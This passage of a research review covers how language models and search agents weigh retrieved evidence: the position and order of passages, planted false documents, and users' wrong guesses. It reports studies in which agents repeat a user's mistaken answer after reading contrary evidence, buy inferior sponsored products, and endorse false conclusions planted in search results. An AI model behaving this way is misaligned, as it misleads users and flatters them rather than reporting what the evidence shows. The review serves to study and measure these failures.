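The search agents adopted the planted answer most often, even when the policy allowed them to overrule the documents. Training that rewards answers based on search results may have led them to rely on whatever they retrieve. But their underlying models also differ from those of the other systems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

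Human reviewers approved 88.1% of a sample of 1,000 altered passages and rejected the rest for flaws such as damaged meaning. Using only the approved passages increased the average gap slightly, from 12.3 to 12.8 points, so bad edits don't explain the gap.

Zhou and colleagues also reworded both policies twice without changing their meaning. In the two models they tested, this changed the gap between the strict and permissive policies by at most 1.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is desirable, because an assistant should follow the meaning of its instructions however the operator phrases them.

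### Where the false statement sits

The position of the altered sentence within its passage also affected the answer, though it should not have. On average, systems adopted the planted answer most often when the sentence came at the end of the passage and least often when it came in the middle. Under the strict policy on TriviaQA, the rates were 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. The order was the same on the other two datasets.

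Not every system followed this pattern. GPT-5.6's strict rate on TriviaQA barely changed, at 20.4% for the beginning, 20.7% for the middle and 19.9% for the end. A more careful check of two models on 300 questions confirmed only part of the pattern. Under the strict policy, the end had more influence than either the beginning or the middle, and it exceeded the middle by 10.9 points in one model and 9.6 in the other. The difference between the beginning and the middle could have been due to chance, as could every difference under the permissive policy.

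The documents stayed in the same order throughout, so this effect is separate from any effect of moving whole passages. Anyone testing two passages of evidence against each other has to put the key sentence in the same place in both, or the effect of its position will be mistaken for a difference in quality.

### Is it a failure to obey?

The strict policy explicitly covers documents that seem mistaken, so the extra 12 points or so are better attributed to the policy than to bad judgement by the model. The rate under the permissive policy is harder to excuse, because the commercial systems could have given the correct answer and were allowed to, yet they gave the planted one about a tenth of the time. Even some of these cases may be defensible, because not every trivia answer is a "well-known fact" and it can be reasonable for a model not to rely on its memory.

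The systems would rank differently if they were judged only on how well they followed instructions. Under the strict policy, the commercial systems gave the planted answer in only 21.9% of cases, so in most cases they did not follow the altered passage as instructed. Other passages in the prompt may sometimes have supported the correct answer, but a low misleading rate still partly reflects a failure to follow instructions, which is a defect for an operator whose documents are more reliable than the model.

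Whether a strict policy is wise depends on how often the documents are right when they conflict with the model. Let *w* be that share. Suppose the strict policy makes the model accept a correct document more often by *b*, and an incorrect one more often by *h*. The net gain in correct answers is then about

*wb* − (1 − *w*)*h*.

Zhou and colleagues estimated both effects in a separate test of two small models on 500 trivia questions. Under the strict policy, Llama 3 8B adopted planted answers 14.0 points more often and Qwen3 8B 9.7 points more often. On questions the models had got wrong unaided, the policy had no clear effect on how often an accurate passage led them to the right answer (−2.1 and +0.1 points). With *b* close to zero, the strict policy does harm without any benefit, however reliable the documents are.

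Trivia is an unfavourable case for the strict policy, though, because models learn a lot of it in training and the answers rarely change. If a law changed last month, a model told to prefer well-known facts might answer from the old law it learned in training instead of the new text. If the documents were right in 90% of such conflicts, with *b* at 10 points and *h* at 14, the strict policy would add 9 − 1.4 = 7.6 correct answers per 100 conflicts.

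*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) proposes a policy between the two. The model should treat the retrieved text as the primary evidence when it agrees with well-established facts, and otherwise prioritise whichever information is more reliable. This avoids blind obedience, but it relies on judgements of reliability that models often fail to make or use.

The experiment also kept systems from giving what may be the best response, which is to report what the document says and add that it appears to be wrong, because they had to reply with a short phrase and no explanation. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to answer from a product guide, and the guide recommends silverroot "at any age". The assistant could write, "Our product guide recommends it at any age, but the trial I know of included only people over 60." This would follow the shop's policy and tell the customer, who can't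 see that policy, where the claim came from and why to doubt it.

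## Does the order of supplied passages matter?

The position of a sentence within a passage can affect an answer, as can the position of the passage among the others. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that language models answered best when the passage containing the answer came first or last in the prompt, and worst when it came in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the drop for GPT-3.5 was more than 20 percentage points.

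Researchers now disagree about how much passage order matters in practice. Some find that it makes almost no difference with real search results, while others find that swapping two documents can reverse a model's answer.

### One good passage among distractors

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the original test on newer models. They mixed one relevant document with 19 others and moved it through five positions. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3 1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions, 2.1 points is about ten questions, and some of that is probably chance, because five scores would nearly always differ somewhat even if position had no effect. Some models had larger gaps in other languages. DeepSeek V3.2's gap was 2.1 points in English and 6.3 in Arabic.

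The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers had picked the 19 other documents at random, whereas a real search returns passages about the right subject. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used distractors that were about the right subject. Vicuna 7B answered 62.8% of questions correctly when the relevant document came first of 20 and 51.3% when it came fifteenth. But Vicuna is also a much older model, so the harder distractors may explain only part of the larger gap.

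Cuconasu and colleagues studied the distractors themselves. They gave a model a question and a single passage without the answer, and told it to decline if the passage didn't help. Their measure is

distracting effect = 1 − *P*(the model declines to answer).

They call a passage a hard distractor if this exceeds 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. With one relevant passage and four weak distractors, Qwen2.5 7B was right 82.7% of the time when the relevant passage came last and 79.0% when it came second. Across their controlled tests, position changed accuracy by up to 5 points. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one had a larger effect, lowering Qwen's accuracy by about 6 points when the hard distractor was in the middle and 7 when it was last.

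The distracting effect of hard distractors was also higher at the beginning or end of the prompt (36–44%) than in the middle (28–34%).

### Why rearranging search results rarely helps

If models read the first and last passages best, developers could put the top-ranked passages there. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with the top five results from real search software. They also tested the original ranking, its reverse, a random order, and an order meant to put likely distractors where the model would notice them least. Across these orders, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B between 68.5% and 71.7%. No order differed significantly from the random one.

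Their explanation is that search software ranks distracting passages highly as well as relevant ones, so a good position helps both. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that moving a passage from the middle to the end raises accuracy by 5 points if the passage contains the answer, and lowers it by 5 points if the passage is a hard distractor. In a controlled test, the experimenter always moves the passage with the answer, and accuracy rises by 5 points. In a real search, the top-ranked passage might contain the answer for 50% of questions, be a hard distractor for 40%, and do neither good nor harm for the other 10%. The average change is then

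0.5 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5 points.

Better search software doesn't necessarily solve this, because the systems that found more relevant passages also returned stronger distractors. With the neural retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages.

This is good evidence that developers shouldn't expect much from optimizing the order of passages. It is weaker evidence that order is harmless, because the effects cancel only in the average. In the invented example, the move makes a correct answer more likely for half the questions and less likely for two fifths of them. People who ask questions in the second group are worse off for no good reason. Average accuracy doesn't show this, so researchers have to count how many individual answers change to test whether an assistant meets the invariance requirement.

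### When the passages contradict each other

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it, and the models received both pages in both orders.

| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Answers that changed |
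|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% |
| Meditron3 8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| Phi-4 | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% |
| Average | 82.5% | 71.4% | 18.6% |

Every model did better with the correct page first, by 2.1 to 19.3 points, although the smallest gap was not statistically significant. With no pages, the models averaged 82.4%. Supplying both pages did not raise this average when the correct page came first, and lowered it by 11 points when the correct page came second.

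Even for Qwen3.5 9B, the steadiest model, moving the incorrect page to the front changed 11.4% of answers, or about one in nine, although accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. There were only two possible answers, so about 6.8% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong and about 4.7% from wrong to right. These changes largely offset each other in the average accuracy.

The models' confidence was a poor sign of whether an answer depended on the order of the pages. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3 8B answered "yes" when the supporting page came first and "no" when it came second, both times with almost 100% probability. The other page, which the test counted as incorrect, stated that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol" but strengthens the heart. A careful assistant could have explained how the two pages differ, but the test allowed only one-word answers.

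That format probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers also turned off the reasoning mode of the two models that normally use one, and all six models are small. Still, it makes sense that order should matter more here than with one good passage among distractors, where the model only has to find the answer. Here it has to choose between two opposite answers, and if it can't judge which is better supported, even a slight preference for one position can decide its answer. The surface-cue explanation predicts this pattern.

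The silverroot trial report and the seller's page conflict in this way, so their order could sway even an assistant that finds both easily.

### First place doesn't always win

Other experiments also found that early documents have more influence, including Naphade's, which used groups of web documents on contested questions. But when Li, Chu and colleagues tested one-sentence claims from users and documents, the last claim had more influence.

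The position of the question might explain the difference. Models leaned toward the last claim when Li, Chu and colleagues put the question after the claims, and toward the first page when Han and colleagues put the question before the pages. In both cases, they favored the text nearest the question. But this can't be a general rule, because a study of Google's Gemma 4, described below, found a preference for the first document even though the question came at the end.

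The direction of the order effect also varies between models given the same prompt. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested 12 models on conflicts between written passages and entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short links such as "Roma, filmed in, Mexico City". They warned the models that the evidence might conflict. When the database entry was false, putting the correct evidence first raised Qwen3 8B's score by 19.7 points out of 100 but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 7.7 and GPT-5.1's by 4.8. When the passage was false, Qwen3 8B's score changed by only 0.3 points.

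Models that reason before answering were generally less affected by passage order. DeepSeek V3.2's gap fell from 7.7 to 4.2 points with reasoning turned on, and o3-mini's gaps were below 1 point with both kinds of conflict. Li, Li and colleagues also found that results varied less with reasoning. They examined 65 questions on which reasoning had improved DeepSeek V3.2's answers. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting information in 38.4% of these cases and to pick out the most relevant document in another 27.7%. Reasoning may therefore help because the model compares the passages before answering.

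More capable models are also less sensitive to order, but their answers still change. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tests 18 models that handle both text and images by reordering answer options, documents and pictures. Answers changed at an average rate of 17% for the best models from three frontier families and 36% for the best models from four open families. These figures combine several kinds of reordering, so they don't show how often document order alone would change an answer. For the seven models asked how confident they were, the stated confidence implied that answers would change less often than they did.

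### Summaries that lean toward the first article

A summary doesn't have to choose between its sources, so their order might instead affect what it emphasizes. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles.

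Ma compared each overview with its sources using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Whatever its stance, an article scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher when it came first than when it came second or third. Scores for second and third place did not differ significantly.

These differences are modest, and position accounted for only 4–7% of the variation in the scores. Two other measures, shared wording and factual consistency, showed no significant effect. The overviews seem to have leaned slightly toward the first article's content, but the scores don't measure whether a reader would notice or come away with a different view. Someone would have to check which arguments each overview included and how much space it gave them.

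### Why there is no single figure for the effect

How much a passage benefits from being placed first depends heavily on the prompt. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) tested a small version of Gemma 4 on 13 pairs of words from project management, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". For each pair, the model received two documents, each recommending a different word, and had to choose between the words.

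A model may simply like one word more, or prefer one type of source. Fitch therefore ran each pair four times, switching both the order of the documents and which document recommended which word. If *w* is the log-odds that the model chooses "Waterfall" over "Agile", the effect of position is

(average *w* when "Waterfall" comes first) − (average *w* when it comes last).

Each average covers one run in which the older document recommended "Waterfall" and one in which the newer document did. Subtracting one average from the other therefore cancels out bias toward a particular word or document.

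Fitch repeated this with ten versions of the prompt. The first document had an advantage in all ten, but its size varied about fivefold, from 0.34 to 1.77. If nothing else favoured either word, a model would choose the first document's word 54% of the time at the low end and 71% at the high end. Even trivial changes could have a large effect. In one pair of versions with neutral headings, replacing phrases like "Agile is the system" with ones like "Agile represents our system" raised that percentage from 62% to 71%.

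The preference for the document placed first was generally stronger when the two documents were worded identically except for the recommended word, possibly because the model had fewer other differences to base its choice on. When the headings and text presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, the source mattered about four times as much as position.

The fivefold range is uncertain. The versions at its two ends differed in their headings as well as their sentences, and Fitch averaged over more arrangements when the documents had different wording, which may have made the effect look smaller in those cases. Among the versions with neutral headings, the effect varied only a little more than twofold. Even that variation shows that a figure from one template doesn't describe the model in general. Han and colleagues' 11-point average gap might be much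 larger or smaller with another prompt, and so might the small gaps that other researchers found.

### When the prompt announces a ranking

An assistant that receives passages in an unexplained order has no good reason to trust the first one more. If an operator tells it that the passages are ranked, the order carries information, and the weight the order deserves depends on what the ranking measures.

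In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) gave three small models ten documents per question and a prompt that described the documents as "ranked from highest to lowest relevance". They measured each document's influence by removing documents in different combinations and recording how the probability of the original answer changed. The first documents had the most influence when the documents were in search order, but influence was spread evenly across positions when the researchers shuffled them.

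The first documents in search order were probably also the most useful, which would explain their influence without any preference for first place. The shuffled result supports this. It also suggests that telling a model the documents are ranked isn't enough to make it prefer the first ones, since the paper gives only one prompt format for each model, which describes the documents as ranked. But the documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, and the researchers didn't test a prompt without that description. Measuring its effect would require changing only that sentence while keeping the documents and their order fixed.

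Models can also learn what position means from their training, without any announcement. Ma, Wang and colleagues worked out what an ideal reader would learn from examples in which one passage contains the answer. Let *r*ⱼ be the probability that this is the passage in place *j*. Then

log *r*ⱼ = log *π*(*j*) + log(*F*(*x*ⱼ) / *G*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)) + a constant.

Here *π*(*j*) is how often the answer appears in place *j* during training, *F*(*x*ⱼ) is how likely an answer passage is to look like passage *x*ⱼ, and *G*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is how likely a distractor in that place is to look like it. Suppose 60% of answer passages closely match the question. If the distractors are in search order, perhaps 30% of those in first place match as closely, but only 10% of those in last place do. For a passage that matches this closely, the ratio of *F* to *G*ⱼ is 2 in first place and 6 in last place, so the reader learns to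 give the same text three times the odds of being the answer when it comes last.

Training had the predicted effect on Vicuna 7B. After training with distractors in search order, it was right 53.3% of the time when the answer came first and 67.5% when it came last. After training with shuffled distractors, the figures were 62.2% and 65.3%. A model can therefore learn a preference for some positions that fits its training examples but causes errors when passages are ordered differently.

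Even an accurate relevance ranking deserves only limited weight. If an operator truthfully says that the silverroot seller's page is the most relevant result, that gives the assistant a reason to look there for an answer, but not to believe the page over the trial.

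## What changes when the assistant does its own searching?

When experimenters supply the passages, the assistant only has to read them. An assistant that does its own searching also writes the queries, chooses which results to open and decides when to stop. An early result or a user's guess can affect each of those decisions.

Suppose the silverroot user adds, "I think it works at any age." The assistant may copy that phrase into its query and get mostly shop pages. If the trial report turns up, the assistant may instead open the seller's page ranked above it. Once it has read a page that answers the question, it may stop looking. It could then accurately report what it read but still miss the one document that limits the claim.

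Xiao and Yu tracked these steps separately. They gave ten models tools for searching by keyword and opening documents. Each question had its own set of 19 to 29 documents about an invented world, so the models couldn't answer from built-in knowledge and the researchers knew which documents supported the right answer. Each search and each document opened counted toward a limit on tool calls.

### A wrong document in first place

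One question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents named Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, and two named Maren Morrow. The first search returned one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document, and only the order of the two candidates' documents varied. The models had three calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the document supporting that answer came first. For comparison, the researchers also tested the models without search, putting all five relevant documents in the prompt. The last column gives the share of search runs in which the model declined to choose.

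| Model | Effect during search | Effect with all evidence supplied | Declined to choose during search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
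| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

When the models searched for evidence themselves, the effect was statistically detectable in every model except Fable 5, which returned so many empty answers that even the direction of its effect is uncertain. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

Xiao and Yu cautiously conclude that answers depend more on the order of early evidence when a model has to search. But the two conditions could also differ in how much evidence the model saw. A model that searched once and opened both candidates' documents had one witness for Ashdown and one for Morrow, so it had little reason to prefer either. With everything in the prompt, it could count three witnesses against two. The tie may therefore explain much of the effect. Han and colleagues found that order changed many answers even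 without searching, when models received one web page on each side. A fairer comparison would supply the same two opposing documents in both orders without a search.

Evenly balanced evidence doesn't justify an answer that depends on which document comes first, because swapping the documents leaves the balance unchanged. The models also went wrong in different ways. In the 200 runs with the wrong document first, Opus 5 opened the opposing document only 58 times. It never gave the wrong answer after opening it, but did so in 43% of the other runs. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the opposing document 193 times and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those runs. Reading the opposing document more often might have helped Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol already read it in nearly every run.

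Opus may have known what the second document claimed without opening it, and decided that it wasn't worth a call. The documents had a median length of 17 or 18 words, and the nine-word snippets in the search results often revealed the name.

Refusals also complicate the results. GLM-5 declined to choose so often that it could hardly have shown a large effect. In the comparison without searching, refusals may have hidden some sensitivity to order, because the main measure counts only wrong answers. Luna almost never gave the wrong answer there, but it gave the right one in 125 of 200 worlds when a wrong document came first and in 141 when a right one did. In the remaining worlds it mostly declined to choose. The difference between 125 and 141 may partly reflect chance, or the order of the other documents, which the researchers shuffled separately for each run.

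The size of the effect also depended on the search rules. In earlier versions of the test, the effect for Opus 5 was 7.0 points under one set of rules and 36.0 under another. The estimates were positive for every model in every version, so they are better evidence that an order effect exists than of how large it is.

### Where a user's wrong guess does its damage

In another experiment, the user named a wrong candidate, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Each candidate had three supporting documents, but the evidence for the right answer was better because it came from firsthand records from the time, while the evidence for the wrong answer came from later accounts. The models had eight calls.

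The first three columns of figures show the drop, in percentage points, when a question included the user's guess, compared with the same question without it. "Counter-evidence" means documents supporting the right answer. The last column shows how often a model gave the user's answer even after opening some of these documents.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding counter-evidence | Drop in opening it | User's answer given after opening it |
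|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

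(The researchers left out Fable 5 because of its missing answers.)

The two GPT models went wrong while writing queries. The share of Luna's queries that contained the user's candidate rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of runs in which its searches turned up counter-evidence fell from 76% to 20.5%. Sol opened counter-evidence in 66 runs and never gave the user's answer in any of them. This is the clearest support so far for the view that the search goes wrong first. However, a keyword tool returns documents that contain the name in the query. A search engine that matches by meaning might have returned the counter-evidence anyway, so the effect could be smaller in a real product.

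Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but opened it less often. Haiku and GLM-5 found and opened it about as often as before, but then gave the wrong answer the user had guessed. Without the guess, they gave that answer after opening counter-evidence only 5% and 1% of the time, respectively. MiniMax did so 23% of the time, so the user's guess can't explain about half of its 45% rate. These late errors could come from a tendency to please the user or from giving the user's word too much weight, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

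Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable harm. Opus 5 included the user's candidate answer in more of its queries (29% rather than 16%) but still found the counter-evidence, so checking a user's guess need not distort the whole search.

A correct guess raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain in Luna. Luna apparently searched for whatever name it received, which confirms a correct guess efficiently but is a poor way to find out that a guess is wrong. Wrong guesses seem to do much more damage here than in Vykopal and colleagues' audit of chat assistants, where writing the prompt as someone who believed the claim barely changed the sources cited. However, that audit used famous claims that fact-checkers had already debunked.

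### Telling the model to look for the other side

Xiao and Yu then tried two extra instructions with six of the models, keeping the user's wrong guess in the prompt. The first was to search for evidence against the model's leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate the model had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Seek opposing evidence: opening it | Read both sides: accuracy | Read both sides: opening counter-evidence |
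|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |

The instruction to seek opposing evidence nearly undid the harm in Sol. The instruction to read both sides helped Sol and Luna about half as much, perhaps because it applies only to candidates the search has already found. If a model has seen only the user's candidate, it can follow the instruction without searching further.

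GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more counter-evidence than before. It was already opening that evidence without the instruction, so the instruction presumably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, possibly because a model that already favors the right answer will look for evidence against it if it follows the instruction, and these worlds contained three such documents. The researchers call these tests exploratory, and the results don't establish which instruction suits which kind of failure.

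The benefit of such advice also varied in a simpler task. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted. Models often proposed examples that fitted their current guess. The paper reports that instructions borrowed from psychology raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those averages match only the six models that reasoned at length before answering. In the five tests without such reasoning, the average was about 19%. It rose to 25% when the model was told to try the opposite of some property of its last example, and fell to 13% when the model was told to look for two complementary rules at once.

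### Dead ends and early stops

An agent that starts badly should notice and change direction. In their third experiment, Xiao and Yu filled each model's history with ten steps of work on a dead end and told it to continue. They counted the model as having changed direction if any later search returned mostly documents from the productive route. They also ran the same models with no history and with an equally long history of irrelevant searches, to separate the effect of the dead end from that of a longer prompt.

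Qwen3-Next changed direction in every run with no search history, in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches, and in 23.5% after the dead-end searches. In seven other models, changes of direction were 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less common after the dead-end searches than after the irrelevant ones. MiniMax showed no reduction. The effect resembles people's reluctance to abandon something they have invested in, but describing the searches as another assistant's work made no detectable difference. The models may just have been continuing the line of enquiry in front of them.

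Other agents stop too early. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that shop on simulated websites. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, the agent visited its page in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. The agent had already visited the page in most runs without buying the product, so greater visibility can't explain the whole change. Prominence evidently also affected how the agent judged the product.

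In a harder version with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs when the site did nothing to steer it. When the site favoured other products, Sol didn't find the best one in any of 50 runs. It stopped on the first page every time and bought something that met the user's basic requirements. Stopping at the first acceptable option is reasonable if the early results are a fair sample, but shops have reasons to skew them.

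Agents may also fail to act on their own judgments of the evidence. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents rarely use their judgments of search results to decide when to stop. The small model Qwen3 8B stopped earlier when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. When the prompt stated a limit on the number of steps, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters tended to answer at that limit, whatever it was.

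### One false source in a long investigation

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results, in invented worlds with thousands of articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it, though it was allowed 100 rounds of tool use. People using the same search tool scored 93% with the false article and 98% without it, although the sample was small.

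The paper suggests that agents trust the top result too much, but it never placed the article lower down, so the article's presence alone may have caused the effect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* They gave deep research agents 100 tasks that each required a long report. For each task, they chose a conclusion they had confirmed to be false and added documents supporting it to the agents' search results. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

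Two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, were each run with three different models. None of their reports endorsed the false conclusion when the search results contained no false documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more false documents raised the rate only a little, to a peak of 61.0% with three. When their position was varied, the rate was 66.2% with the false documents at the front of the results, 65.5% where their relevance put them, and 64.5% at the back.

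Rank therefore mattered far less here than in the tests with three tool calls. The agents could consider the lower results, and many of the false documents described things that don't exist, such as an invented software feature. Few real pages would contradict such a claim directly. An agent would have to doubt the claim because no other source mentioned it, which is harder than choosing between two names.

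The false documents succeeded 40.5% of the time when they arrived with the first search and 85.5% when they arrived with the last, which left no later search to turn up contrary evidence. They also succeeded more often when they appeared to come from authoritative institutions (61.0%) than from low-authority sources (46.2%), and when they were written like scientific papers (61.0%) rather than social media posts (37.5%). Giving more weight to a respected institution is sensible, but a document can be written like a scientific paper without any research behind it.

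The researchers had kept only documents that the same three models all flagged as misleading when asked to check them individually with a search tool. The models could therefore detect the problem, but mostly didn't check for it while writing a report. A prompt telling DeerFlow's agents to corroborate important claims lowered the failure rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues also worked out where the systems differed. Since no report endorsed a false conclusion without the agent having retrieved a false document,

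failure rate = share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a false document × share of those in which it endorsed the conclusion.

With the model Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker encountered the false documents in 72% of tasks and endorsed their conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. DeerFlow's figures were 94% and 80.9%, for an overall rate of 76%, so most of the gap came from how often each system encountered the documents. With Qwen3.5, both systems encountered them in nearly every task, but DeerFlow then endorsed the conclusion more often (61.9% against 51.0%). Because the overall rate combines both steps, a developer who saw only that figure might try to fix the wrong one.

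Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was much more sensitive to authority, endorsing the conclusion in 8% of reports when the sources had low authority. However, the researchers had to supply the documents through its interface for local sources, so the system may have treated them as material the user wanted it to rely on.

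### Estimating what the agent did not read

A search can mislead an assistant even when none of the documents are false. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, had the small model Llama 3.2 3B read 50 posts about remote work and then choose a company policy. When most of the posts favoured the office, it switched from a remote-first policy to a hybrid one in 34 of 50 runs. Reordering a fixed, balanced set of posts had no significant effect. Another small model chose the hybrid policy every time, and three GPT-5.6 models showed no significant effect on any single decision with 45 documents. Llama was right to respond to what it read, but it had no way to detect that somebody had picked the posts to favour one side.

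Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, propose a way to audit this. They score each document in a fixed collection from −1 (against a claim) to +1 (for it) and take the average over the whole collection as the target. The simple estimate averages only the documents the agent read. Their correction starts with a prediction for every document, made before the search, and adjusts it using the documents read:

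estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) · Σ (*Y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (*N* · *p*ₜ · *s*ₜ).

Here *m̄* is the average prediction, *K* is the maximum number of documents the agent can read, and *N* is the size of the collection. For the document read at step *t*, *Y*ₜ is its actual score, *m*ₜ its predicted score, *p*ₜ the probability that the search would select it, and *s*ₜ the probability that the search would reach that step.

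Suppose a collection has ten documents about silverroot, with an average predicted score of 0.2, and the agent reads just one. That document scores 1, which is 0.4 above its predicted score of 0.6. If the search had a 40% chance of selecting it, the adjustment is 0.4 / (10 × 0.4) = 0.1, and the estimate becomes 0.3. If the chance was only 5%, the adjustment is 0.8 and the estimate becomes 1. A document counts for less when the search was more likely to select it. An estimate based on so few documents can vary widely, so the researchers then moved it part of the way back toward the average prediction.

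An early result can redirect much of an assistant's later searching. One study tested this on a public research agent with 36 debatable claims, putting either supporting or opposing documents first. Three repetitions of each gave 216 searches in 108 matched pairs. Both searches in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth round 63.9% of pairs had different queries and 75.0% had selected different sequences of documents.

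After two documents, the simple average missed the target by 0.573 on average and the corrected estimate by 0.229. Reversing the order changed the simple average by 0.585 and the corrected estimate by 0.075. Much of that improvement came from the predictions, which missed by 0.240 on their own and didn't change with the order because they ignored the search. Compared with the predictions alone, the corrected estimate was slightly more accurate but somewhat more sensitive to order.

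The method also requires a known collection and a record of every selection probability. In the test, the researchers replaced the agent's search tool with one that selected documents by a weighted random draw, which no ordinary web search does. The corrected estimate is meant to remove the distortion that the search introduced into what the agent read, so a developer can't use it to measure that distortion. To measure it, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 4,800 searches, switching the agent's choice of documents and its stopping rule on and off. The effect of the agent's document choices was fairly repeatable across runs on the same question, but the effect of its stopping decisions was not.

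How good the target is depends on how the documents are weighted. Xiao, Wang and colleagues counted every document equally, though they allow for weighting by quality or removing copies. If the silverroot collection held one trial report and nine sellers' pages, even a perfect estimate of the unweighted average would strongly favour "any age".

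## How the failures are measured and told apart

Many studies score an assistant by its concession rate, the share of challenges after which it gives the answer the user wants. Suppose two assistants each face 100 users who are right and 100 who are wrong. The first concedes to 60 users in each group, and the second concedes to 90 of the users who are right and 30 of those who are wrong. Both have a concession rate of 60%, although only the second concedes more often to users who are right.

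In the benchmark SycEval, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases across three models that are now old. In 43.52% of all cases, the model had changed a wrong answer to the correct one, so about three quarters of the reported "sycophancy" was correction. Such a rate also depends on how many mistakes a model makes to begin with, because a user can correct only a wrong answer.

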